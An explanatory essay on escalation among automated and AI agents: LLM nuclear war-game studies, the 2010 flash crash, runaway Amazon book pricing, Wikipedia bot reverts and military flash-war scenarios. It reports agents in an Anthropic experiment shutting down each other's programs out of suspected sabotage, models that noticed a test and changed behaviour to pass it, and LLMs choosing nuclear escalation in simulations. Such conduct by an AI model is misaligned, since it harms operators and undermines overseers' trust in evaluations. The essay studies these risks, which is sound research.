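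No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game. These ranged from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Payne finds the lack of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that in the models' reasoning every concession ruins a state's reputation.

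The scoring probably also contributed to the models' refusal to concede. Territory was zero-sum, the side that took the milder action lost ground, and no settlement let both sides gain by giving something up. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challengers. A concession could limit a side's military losses, but it brought that side closer to defeat. The models' refusal to concede is therefore poor evidence of how they would act in a crisis where a compromise could benefit both sides.

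Not every game escalated far. In a scenario about alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini reached level 850, a threat to destroy cities, in a game of 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond 125, the lowest nuclear level, where a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. As with the patrol systems, the course of the contest seemed to depend on how both sides responded, though there were too few games to be sure.

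### What the 95 percent counts

Accounts of one well-known figure from the tournament differ. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. The title of King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling, which means alerts and threats, but the text quotes Payne as saying that there was tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) writes that battlefield nuclear weapons were deployed in almost all games.

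The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95 percent of games, and that at least one side reached level 450, the tactical threshold, in the same share. Each figure works out to 20 of 21 games. The exception for level 450 must be the long game between two copies of GPT-5.2, which stopped at 125. King's College London adds that crossing the tactical threshold was less common than signaling. That is true of the individual models, which signaled in 93 to 100 percent of their games and reached level 450 in 64 to 86 percent.

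"Nuclear use in 95 percent of games" is probably a little too strong. Payne counts everything from level 450 upward as tactical use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, not strikes. He mentions in an appendix that states made such threats three times when no one had crossed the nuclear threshold. If those were three separate games in which no strike followed, the number of games with nuclear use would fall to 17 of 21, or 81 percent. The count also seems to include levels that a side reached by accident, as the count of all-out wars does. The published figures firmly support only that in 20 of 21 games, at least one side's action ended up at level 450 or higher.

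### Attack or wait

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) reduced the problem to two actions, attacking and doing nothing. The outcomes have the same ranking as in the game of light and heavy patrols, with attacking in place of a heavy patrol, but here the first attack ends the game.

GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played four versions of the game 20 times, for a total of 320 games. Every game lasted at most 10 periods, but the agents knew this in only one version.

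| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown (baseline) | 65% | 51 of 52 |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% | 59 of 65 |
| Two agents, length known | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two agents, length unknown, with messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 |

Baseline wars came almost at once, which indicates pre-emption rather than a gradual spiral, since agents in period 1 had no earlier moves to react to. The design also ruled out a gradual spiral, because agents had no milder hostile action to start with and no chance to answer an attack. One GPT-5 agent justified its attack by writing that it "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". This resembles the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, but an agent trying to exploit a peaceful opponent would make the same choice, because attacking gives a higher payoff in any single period whatever the other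 side does. Chupilkin warns that the agents' written reasons are generated text and do not give direct access to a state of mind.

Across the four versions, 96.3 percent of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5 percent of Sonnet's. None of Sonnet's baseline games ended in war, but when it was told that the game would last exactly 10 periods, all 20 of its games did.

Game theorists call the reasoning behind this result backward induction. In period 10, neither side has a future to protect, so each expects the other to attack. Restraint in period 9 therefore cannot earn restraint in period 10, which removes the reason to hold back in period 9, and the same argument applies back to period 1. Several agents wrote out these steps. Chupilkin changed only what the agents knew, so the experiment tests the effect of a known end more cleanly than Payne's deadlines do. Knowing the end also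 brought the conflict forward. Only one of the 80 wars began in period 10, whereas half of Payne's deadline games ended within two turns of the limit.

The agents became more aggressive when a third was added. With three agents, 62 percent were attacking when their game ended, compared with 49 percent in the baseline. This agrees with the theoretical results in which contests become harder to settle as players join. A third agent would make war more likely even if every agent were as peaceful as before, because one more agent could attack.

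Chupilkin credits signaling, reciprocity and trust for the drop in wars from 65 to 42.5 percent of games when agents could exchange messages. The timing of the wars makes this doubtful. Agents could read each other's messages only from period 2 onward, yet the number of wars in period 1 had already fallen from 51 to 33. The agents must have responded to the prospect of exchanging messages or to the different wording of the prompt. Reading the messages could have prevented very few wars, because games that survived period 1 nearly always stayed peaceful even without them. A later war broke out in one of the 29 surviving baseline games and in one of the 47 with messages.

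### The same question asked five times

A study of single decisions can show how much of this behavior depends on interaction. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and added sentences to the text to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

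In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Recommendations to use nuclear force made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude made none.

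GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's tournament, where it reached level 450 in all eight games with a deadline. The results differ partly because this study's figure is a share of answers, while the tournament's is a share of whole games. Payne's deadline games averaged about 11 turns, and an agent with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use at least one in about 20 percent of games that long, still far below eight out of eight. Some of those eight games may have involved only threats, but the pressure of the contest probably explains much of the remaining difference.

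The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. No single number, such as 0.9 boats for every boat it meets, would describe how such an agent responds to a provocation. Its average response might be mild but an occasional one extreme, and an opposing agent would react to the extreme one. This would have the same effect as Payne's accident rule, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

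Consistency does not imply restraint, though. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them. For instance, a quarter of the reviewed answers for China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The rate did not change significantly for the other five models.

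### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that the stakes are invented. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. A blog post, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, points out that no people played his game, so he has no direct evidence that people would have been more careful in it. That is a fair criticism of claims about how models differ from humans. These objections matter less for predicting what the models would do in use, because a model advising a real government would also have nothing of its own to lose. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more in the future.

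Victory conditions that reward force are a more serious problem. Payne describes his scenarios as deliberately artificial and says that territory stands for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most real crises are not like that. Rivera's simulation had no winner, and its models still built up their forces, so a reward for winning cannot explain all of the escalation. But some of its nations had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it. Rivera and colleagues reply that real operators would also give their systems goals and historical background. They accept that other prompts could have made the agents more or less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter later reduced escalation in the same war game with simple interventions.

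Payne also answers the charge that his Cold War setting primed the models for confrontation. He argues that some historical grounding is useful, that each model played both states, and that the three models behaved very differently given the same descriptions. These points show that the setting did not dictate the models' behavior, but only games with a different setting could show how much it raised the level of violence for all three. Chupilkin defends his choice of wording more firmly. He argues that because nobody can list all possible prompts, researchers should ask whether results hold across models within one design, as his mostly do. That is enough for comparing versions of his game, but it gives no reason to expect war in 65 percent of games under another prompt.

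Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

Fixed menus may hide the answers a model would give freely. Jensen and colleagues defend them because military planners also give leaders a short list of options. To check whether the menus affected the answers, they repeated some prompts with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. Only one of the 40 alternatives the models proposed across all subjects had a nuclear element. In arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation ("we will if you will"). Such offers are a common way out of a crisis, but a menu of separate actions doesn't include them.

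More realistic scenarios may also produce less extreme results. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense institute RUSI, Leo Keay writes that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of specific conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. Sides typically used nuclear weapons when they were about to lose in the theater of war, and often only in a limited way. Most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. However, Keay gave the model a library of military doctrine and required it to weigh escalation against restraint, so his milder results may come as much from those instructions as from the realism of the scenarios.

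The models in all these studies are also out of date. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models he tested soon, and by late 2026 they had. Newer models have not been reliably more peaceful so far. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues tested 12 later models and found escalation similar to that in Rivera's study, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

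*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 one-shot dilemmas, many of them about topics such as autonomous weapons. In 39 percent of cases, the models failed to choose the action that was best for both sides together. In dilemmas with the structure of the patrol game, GPT-4o chose restraint 79 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-5.2 did so only 59 percent of the time. For each model, at most 2 percent of samples showed signs that it had recognized a test and changed its behavior to pass it.

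These dilemmas also cast doubt on the idea that each developer's models have a consistent personality. Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk" and describes GPT-5.2 as passive until a deadline approaches, and he sees similar personalities in earlier versions of the same models. In his tournament, Claude reached level 450 in 86 percent of games and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. But Cobben and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Opus chose restraint in 98 percent of the patrol-type dilemmas, far more often than GPT-5.2. In Chupilkin's game, Anthropic's model was also the most peaceful of the four and GPT-5 the most warlike. The model versions differ between studies, which may partly explain the reversal. Still, a navy that used Payne's tournament to choose the more restrained supplier would have chosen the one whose model was more aggressive in the other two tests.

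## What happened when automated traders, sellers and editors met

Outside those experiments, automated systems have interacted without anyone planning it, in financial markets, in an online bookshop and on Wikipedia. Most of these systems followed much simpler rules than a language model does, and their interactions left records that outsiders could examine.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. That September, the staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), completed the official account of this "flash crash", *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. It centers on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and was then worth about $55,000.

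Prices had already fallen that day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against further losses on its shares. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

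Such a rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. That afternoon, much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds and seldom hold much for long. They first bought about 3,000 contracts, which slowed the fall, and then began selling them. According to the official report, the combined selling pushed the E-Mini down by about 3 percent in the four minutes from 2:41.

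The high-frequency traders were soon trading largely with one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of all trading, yet their combined holdings changed by only about 200 contracts. The CFTC's economists called this "hot potato" volume. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the price fell another 1.7 percent in those 14 seconds. In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, warned that heavy trading in a volatile market does not reliably show that a seller can find buyers.

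If ten traders passed the same contract along, the sell program's rule counted ten trades. Every 10,000 contracts of such trading raised the program's sales target for the next minute by 900 contracts. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the official findings, describes the resulting loop, in which the program's sales raised trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

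This loop would run away if each contract the program sold led it to sell more than one contract in the next minute, which is a feedback gain above 1. Because the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume, each contract it sold would have to lead to more than about 11 contracts of trading within a minute. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the surge in trading at 14 times the size of the sell program. That would give a gain of about 1.26, but other sellers caused part of the surge, so the true gain may have been below 1.

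### Five seconds without trading

By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. When trading resumed, it steadied and then rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes.

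The sell program sold faster after the pause than before it, so the pause did not work by slowing the program. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than 7,000 a minute, while the price was rising. How fast the program sold therefore cannot by itself explain the crash, and the supply of buyers mattered at least as much.

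Kirilenko and colleagues compared the accounts that ended the day with large net purchases to those that ended it with large net sales. While the price was falling, the large sellers sold 83,599 contracts net and the large buyers bought only 49,665. During the recovery the amounts were almost equal, with 110,177 sold and 110,369 bought. They argue that a short pause in trading stops traders from racing to get ahead of one another and gives willing buyers time to place their orders together. The price turned within seconds of the pause, so a coincidence is unlikely, although nobody can test what would have happened without it.

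Many individual shares kept falling after trading in the E-Mini had been stopped and its price had begun to recover, partly because earlier price drops had triggered customers' standing orders to sell. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel these trades as clearly erroneous.

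### The dispute over the cause

News organizations identified the mutual fund company as Waddell & Reed. It denied that its trades had been disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. The trading figures give the denial some support, since the program's 35,000 contracts were only about 37 percent of what all the large sellers sold during the fall. The official report's case against the program rests mainly on how fast it sold. The same trader had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using methods that also took account of price and time, but this time it took about 20 minutes.

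Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders, whom many investors blamed for the crash, contributed to it but did not cause it. The 16 high-frequency accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, a small amount compared with the sale of 75,000. During the fall, they responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days. In his slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle adds that their holdings were also too small to have prevented the crash.

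High-frequency traders contributed through a habit that does little harm on calm days. When only a few buy orders remain at the current price, they quickly sell to those buyers and then offer to buy at the next price down. On 6 May they made 26 percent of all sales to waiting buyers, but 39 percent of those in the last 100 contracts before a price drop. Slower traders who had offered to buy at the old price lost money. Kirilenko and colleagues argue that such losses lead them to offer less, which makes prices move faster and gives high-frequency traders more reason to hurry. The most cautious slower traders eventually withdraw.

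The official report's account of how the crash began drew partly on an early version of this study, so the agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than if they were independent. Kirilenko had worked at the CFTC, which authorized the release of a revised version in 2014, but the study gives its authors' views, not the agency's. The trading data are confidential, so Kirilenko and colleagues think other researchers will probably never be able to check the results.

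In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-Mini market by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. Part of the pressure on prices may therefore have been deliberate, although nobody has suggested that he or the mutual fund company wanted the whole market to collapse.

If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, an engineer testing the high-frequency programs on the three days before the crash would have found little wrong with them. The programs hardly changed, but the gain of the whole market rose because buyers were scarce and a very large seller had arrived.

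### A $23.7 million book about flies

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon produced a much simpler runaway escalation. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes it in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. A member of his lab wanted a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

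Eisen watched the page and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The feedback gain was therefore

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

Each round raised both prices by almost 27 percent, so they doubled about every three days. The rules closely match the recorded prices. Early on, Eisen saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at the same rate would bring it to about $23.7 million, its peak on 18 April.

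The spiral could have begun at a perfectly ordinary price. After n rounds, a starting price P becomes P × 1.2684ⁿ. From $134.97, the price to which bordeebook later returned, the spiral needs 51 rounds to pass $23 million:

| Rounds | Bordeebook's price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $134.97 |
| 10 | about $1,450 |
| 20 | about $15,700 |
| 30 | about $169,000 |
| 40 | about $1.8 million |
| 51 | about $24.9 million |

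At one round a day, that is just over seven weeks. If the price had started at $35.54, the climb would have taken only six more rounds.

Each rule probably made sense to the seller who chose it. Profnath presumably wanted to offer the cheapest new copy by a small margin. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook didn't own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed to charge considerably more than profnath did. On this account, neither seller intended the price to escalate into the millions.

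Neither program had a maximum price, and neither appears to have taken sales into account. A pricing program that learned from its profits, like the ones that learned to keep prices high in simulations, might have limited the spiral, because its profits would have fallen once customers stopped buying.

On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's rule soon brought its price down to $134.97. Eisen infers that someone had noticed. One seller could end the spiral alone because the other's program followed price cuts as well as increases. But the cut did not change the gain, so if both sellers had then left their old rules running, the book would have cost more than $700 again within a week.

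### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia seemed to offer evidence of such conflicts on a much larger scale. Its volunteers run bots, programs that fix links, remove vandalism and do other routine work. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. In a revert, one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

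On the English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, while human editors reverted one another an average of three times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues took this as a sign that even simple programs designed to be helpful can end up in lasting conflict because their owners have no formal way to coordinate.

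The totals are less dramatic given how much bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. An average of 105 reverts over ten years is less than one a month, and reverts in a dispute between two bots were typically a month apart. Most disagreements involved bots that maintained links between language editions, probably because the editions had slightly different naming rules.

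In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017), Geiger and Halfaker asked whether these reverts were conflicts. They sorted the reverts by the short explanations that editors attach to their changes, and studied examples in the context of Wikipedia's procedures. They found that the great majority were routine and productive, and some were even collaborative.

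In March 2013, just after the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia, all within 20 days. Wikipedia had moved its links between languages into a central database, and Addbot was clearing away the old copies. Its operator had proposed the job in advance, and Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had discussed and approved it. By a simple count of reverts, this planned cleanup would be the most aggressive bot conflict on record. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* notes that several routine jobs require bots to revert one another.

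Geiger and Halfaker accept that bots sometimes have edit wars, in which two editors repeatedly undo each other's changes, but they distinguish these from single reverts. Even in an edit war, each revert only returns the page to an earlier state, so a war between two bots repeats without escalating. The total number of reverts between bots rose throughout the decade, but so did the number of bots and the amount of work they did.

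Wikipedia's rules also limited how far a fight between bots could escalate. Bots usually had to wait ten seconds between edits, or five when removing vandalism, and any administrator could block a bot that malfunctioned or went beyond its approved task. This evidence therefore comes from a closely supervised setting, and Tsvetkova and colleagues caution that it may not represent the malicious bots found elsewhere online.

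### AI agents on a shared computer

These older programs did not try to work out why another program was interfering with them. Language-model agents can, and in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, doing so seems to have made the conflict worse. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave several agents access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite the same software in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed.

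Within four hours of noticing one another, the agents had concluded that their rivals were deliberately sabotaging them. They began shutting down each other's running programs and became locked in what Anthropic called "conflict loops". One agent later admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background). Anthropic warned that the tendencies of current models can cause whole systems to fail unexpectedly.

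The episode resembles Jervis's spiral model, in which each side mistakes the other's ordinary precautions for hostility. The agents also adapted to what they saw the others do. Anthropic had given them incompatible tasks, so some conflict was almost certain, but the tasks did not require sabotage. Machine describes the loops as escalating, but if two agents just keep shutting down each other's programs, the conflict is repeating rather than growing.

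A single agent can run up a huge bill or produce a flood of activity on its own, so neither is enough to show that two systems were provoking each other. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security firm Mandiant. An AI agent correcting errors in a financial company's accounts met a corrupted entry, could not fix it, and kept trying. With no attacker or rival agent involved, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000.

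Many companies now build their agents on the same few language models, which creates another route to sudden collective failure. Nagaraj and Lee show that when a fleet of agents shares one model, adding more agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in that model. Agents that copy one another increase the harm further. In a simplified version, each agent's chance of a harmful action is a base rate plus J times the fleet average, so the average equals the base rate divided by 1 − J. That is twice the base rate when J is 0.5 and ten times the base rate when J is 0.9. Nagaraj and Lee chose their numbers for illustration, and they describe fitting such models to real market data as the main open problem.

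### Stopping the process and undoing the damage

The flash crash and the book prices are good evidence that separately built systems can drive each other to extremes their owners did not want, but much weaker evidence about learning. The sell program and both booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, and the Wikipedia bots mostly did too. Some high-frequency trading programs may have adjusted themselves to market data, but their response to prices changed so little during the fall that learning is unlikely to explain the crash. Of these cases, only Anthropic's experiment involved agents that clearly adapted to one another, and the company controlled that experiment.

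In each case somebody also had the power to intervene. The exchange could halt trading without asking the traders, an administrator could block a bot, and Amazon could have removed both listings if the sellers had never noticed. Much of the damage was reversible too. Cancelling a trade returns the shares and money to their previous owners, although it does not help an investor who sold in panic at a price just outside the cancellation limit.

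Two hostile states have no exchange with authority over them, and they cannot undo a missile strike. Nagaraj and Lee analyze irreversible actions mathematically. They assume that no reviewer can catch such an action between the agent's decision and its effect. Under that assumption, monitoring and emergency controls used while the agents are running do not change the chance that the action eventually happens. Designers can lower that chance only beforehand, for example by never giving the agents the ability to take the action.

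## Military evidence: war games, deployed weapons and near misses

The "flash war" that Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018), his book about autonomous weapons, resembles the 2010 crash in US share prices, but he points out that nobody would have the authority to halt a war. Critics reply that ships and missiles cannot fight at the speed of trading programs, and that governments decide on the most important steps.

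### How a flash war could start

Suppose countries A and B both arm their boats in a strait with automatic weapons. Each keeps its software secret because an enemy who knew the rules could exploit them, so no engineer has tested the two systems together. In a crisis, both commanders set their systems to respond immediately, since a boat that waits may sink before it can fire. One of B's drones strays too close to one of A's boats, and A's system shoots it down. B's system classifies this as an attack and fires at the boat. By the time an officer on either side has read the first alert, the systems have exchanged fire several times.

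The officers could switch their systems off, but whoever did so first would leave their boats undefended while the other side kept firing. Their choice is therefore a version of the game of light and heavy patrols, because each side does better by keeping its systems on, whatever the other does.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* concludes that human oversight may only delay escalation unless some mechanism can halt every side. The essay attributes part of the danger to the systems' purpose. If a system maximizes the chance of winning a battle, escalation may be its best immediate move, even when victory would set off a wider war that its own government wanted to avoid.

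The essay attributes the flash crash mainly to high-frequency trading programs, but the crash also required a very large seller and a shortage of buyers. A flash war would probably need comparable conditions, such as forces already crowded together and ready to fire.

Two systems with fixed rules could follow every step of this scenario. Learning would add a difficulty, because the rules the systems used in the crisis might differ from the ones engineers had tested.

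*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) examines how governments might turn an exchange of fire between machines into a war without meaning to. Johnson starts from three causes of inadvertent escalation identified by the political scientist Barry Posen: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military doctrine. For example, a state may build conventional weapons for its own defense that a rival sees as a threat to its nuclear forces. If the rival responds with threats, the first state may mistake them for unprovoked hostility. Once fighting starts, both sides have less time to correct such mistakes, and Johnson expects digital technology to shorten that time further.

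Johnson also discusses the "capability/vulnerability paradox". Suppose a satellite link makes A's fleet stronger, but A's patrols depend on it. B then has a reason to strike first by cutting the link, and A, knowing this, has a reason to attack before B can cut it.

These arguments are theoretical, and Johnson does not estimate how often such things happen. He also argues that technology leads to war mainly by changing what leaders believe about each other's power and intentions. If he is right, two machines could exchange fire for ten seconds without starting a war, as long as both governments recognized the exchange as a malfunction.

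### Decision speed and weapon speed

Software cannot remove the physical delays of combat. Boats have to sail to the strait, and crews have to reload once they have fired. To see how much these delays matter, let d be the time each side takes to decide and w the time its action then takes to have an effect. If the feedback gain G is above 1, the level of conflict doubles in a time of

T = (ln 2 / ln G) × (d_A + w_A + d_B + w_B).

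For the patrol boats' original gain of 1.21, the first factor is about 3.6 rounds. Suppose boats need six hours to reach the strait, while a cyber attack takes effect in one second:

| Type of contest | Doubling time if each decision takes an hour | Doubling time if each decision takes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol boats | 51 hours | 44 hours |
| Cyber attacks | 7.3 hours | 15 seconds |

Automation shortens the boats' doubling time by only 14 percent, and officers would still have almost two days to notice the escalation. In the cyber contest, automation removes nearly all the time in which a person could intervene. The risk of a flash war is therefore greatest where the speed of escalation is limited by decisions rather than by weapons.

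Leaders also reserve decisions about the largest escalations for themselves. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, US commanders say people will still make the final decisions on military strikes (the "kill chain" is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it). In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off. He said killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An automatic system ordered to destroy any battery that fired on it would have struck back.

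A person who makes the final decision may still have little information to base it on. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay describes a hypothetical AI system that warns of Russian tanks crossing into NATO territory, or of Chinese paratroopers on their way to Taiwan, and proposes several responses. With only minutes to act, a commander could not check the warning and might simply approve one of the responses. This would weaken the human check that the reply to the flash-war argument depends on, although it would not be a loop between two machines.

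### Air defense, swarms, cyber operations and nuclear warning

Air defense crews already work close to the limits of human reaction time. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, with very little time to check, fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. The victims were on the same side as the batteries, so nobody fired back and neither error escalated.

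An air defense system that only destroys incoming missiles gives the attacker little new to respond to, and it can even calm a conflict by reducing the damage that leaders feel they must avenge. The risk of escalation rises if the system is also allowed to fire at the launchers, because it would then be attacking the other side's territory and crews, perhaps within seconds of a false alarm.

Drone swarms fight at short range, where flight takes minutes or less, so decision speed matters much more than it does for boats. Their supply of ammunition limits how long they can fight. Suppose each side has 100 single-use drones, A starts by launching 5, and each side's salvo is 10 percent larger than the one it has just faced. Both sides would run out in the ninth round. If a round took ten seconds, the fight would last less than a minute and a half, while resupply might take days. The escalation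 would stop only when both stocks were gone, and people would have had almost no chance to intervene before then.

A cyberattack can take effect almost at once if the attacker already has access to the target's network. But gaining that access can take weeks or months, and defenders can often close a weakness after seeing an attacker use it. Prepared attacks therefore run out, much as drones do. AI tools that found new weaknesses quickly would replenish them, and the limited supply would then provide less protection against escalation.

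A fast cyber exchange could also start a slower and more dangerous conflict. Johnson gives the example of a third party that attacks a state's nuclear command systems while posing as someone else. The victim may conclude from the intrusion that its main adversary is preparing a first strike. Two automated cyber systems could create the same impression by accident if one of them, while looking for a useful target, entered a network that also carried nuclear communications.

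The time a government has to respond to a warning of nuclear attack depends on how long the missiles take to arrive. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour, while one launched from a nearby submarine may take less than fifteen minutes. Automating the response would not make these missiles arrive any sooner. A government that can retaliate after absorbing an attack has much more to gain from finding out whether the attack is real than from responding before it must.

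In two Cold War false alarms, officers weighed warnings of a missile attack against other evidence. In November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live computers of the North American air defense command and appeared as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

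In both cases, more automation would probably have helped if it had compared the sensors sooner and found the contradiction, but it could have been catastrophic if it had launched missiles in response to a single warning. Automated nuclear warning systems are therefore most dangerous when a government gives up time it physically has, for instance because it fears that a first strike would destroy its ability to respond.

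### People in command of automated forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known war game about such forces. Human players represented governments in a fictional future crisis in East Asia, with AI and autonomous weapons in wide use. They could decide how much freedom to give their machines.

Some players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, much as a government might raise the alert level of its forces. Wong and colleagues report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. They also suggest that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those that show a wish to de-escalate.

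Perhaps the most useful observation for the flash-war debate is that a government may deliberately remove the human check during a crisis, when that check matters most, to signal its determination. A threat to hand control to a machine is frightening because it makes an accident more likely. This weakens the usual reply to the flash-war argument, that governments will keep people in control because they want to avoid accidents. The later escalation would be inadvertent, although somebody had deliberately accepted the risk of it.

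A single game cannot show how often this would happen, because other players might have chosen differently in the same crisis. RAND had no matching game without autonomous forces, so the result cannot show how much of the escalation was due to them. The machines were simulated, and the people running the game had to decide how they would behave. If these people expected fast machines to escalate, the result may partly reflect that expectation. The game also did not test learning between opposing systems. It supports the modest conclusion that experienced people can create the conditions for a flash war while pursuing sensible aims.

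Surveys suggest that people are less inclined to escalate when an attack comes through a computer network. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks, and varied the means of attack separately from its effects. Respondents were considerably less willing to retaliate with force against a cyber attack than against a physical attack that did the same damage.

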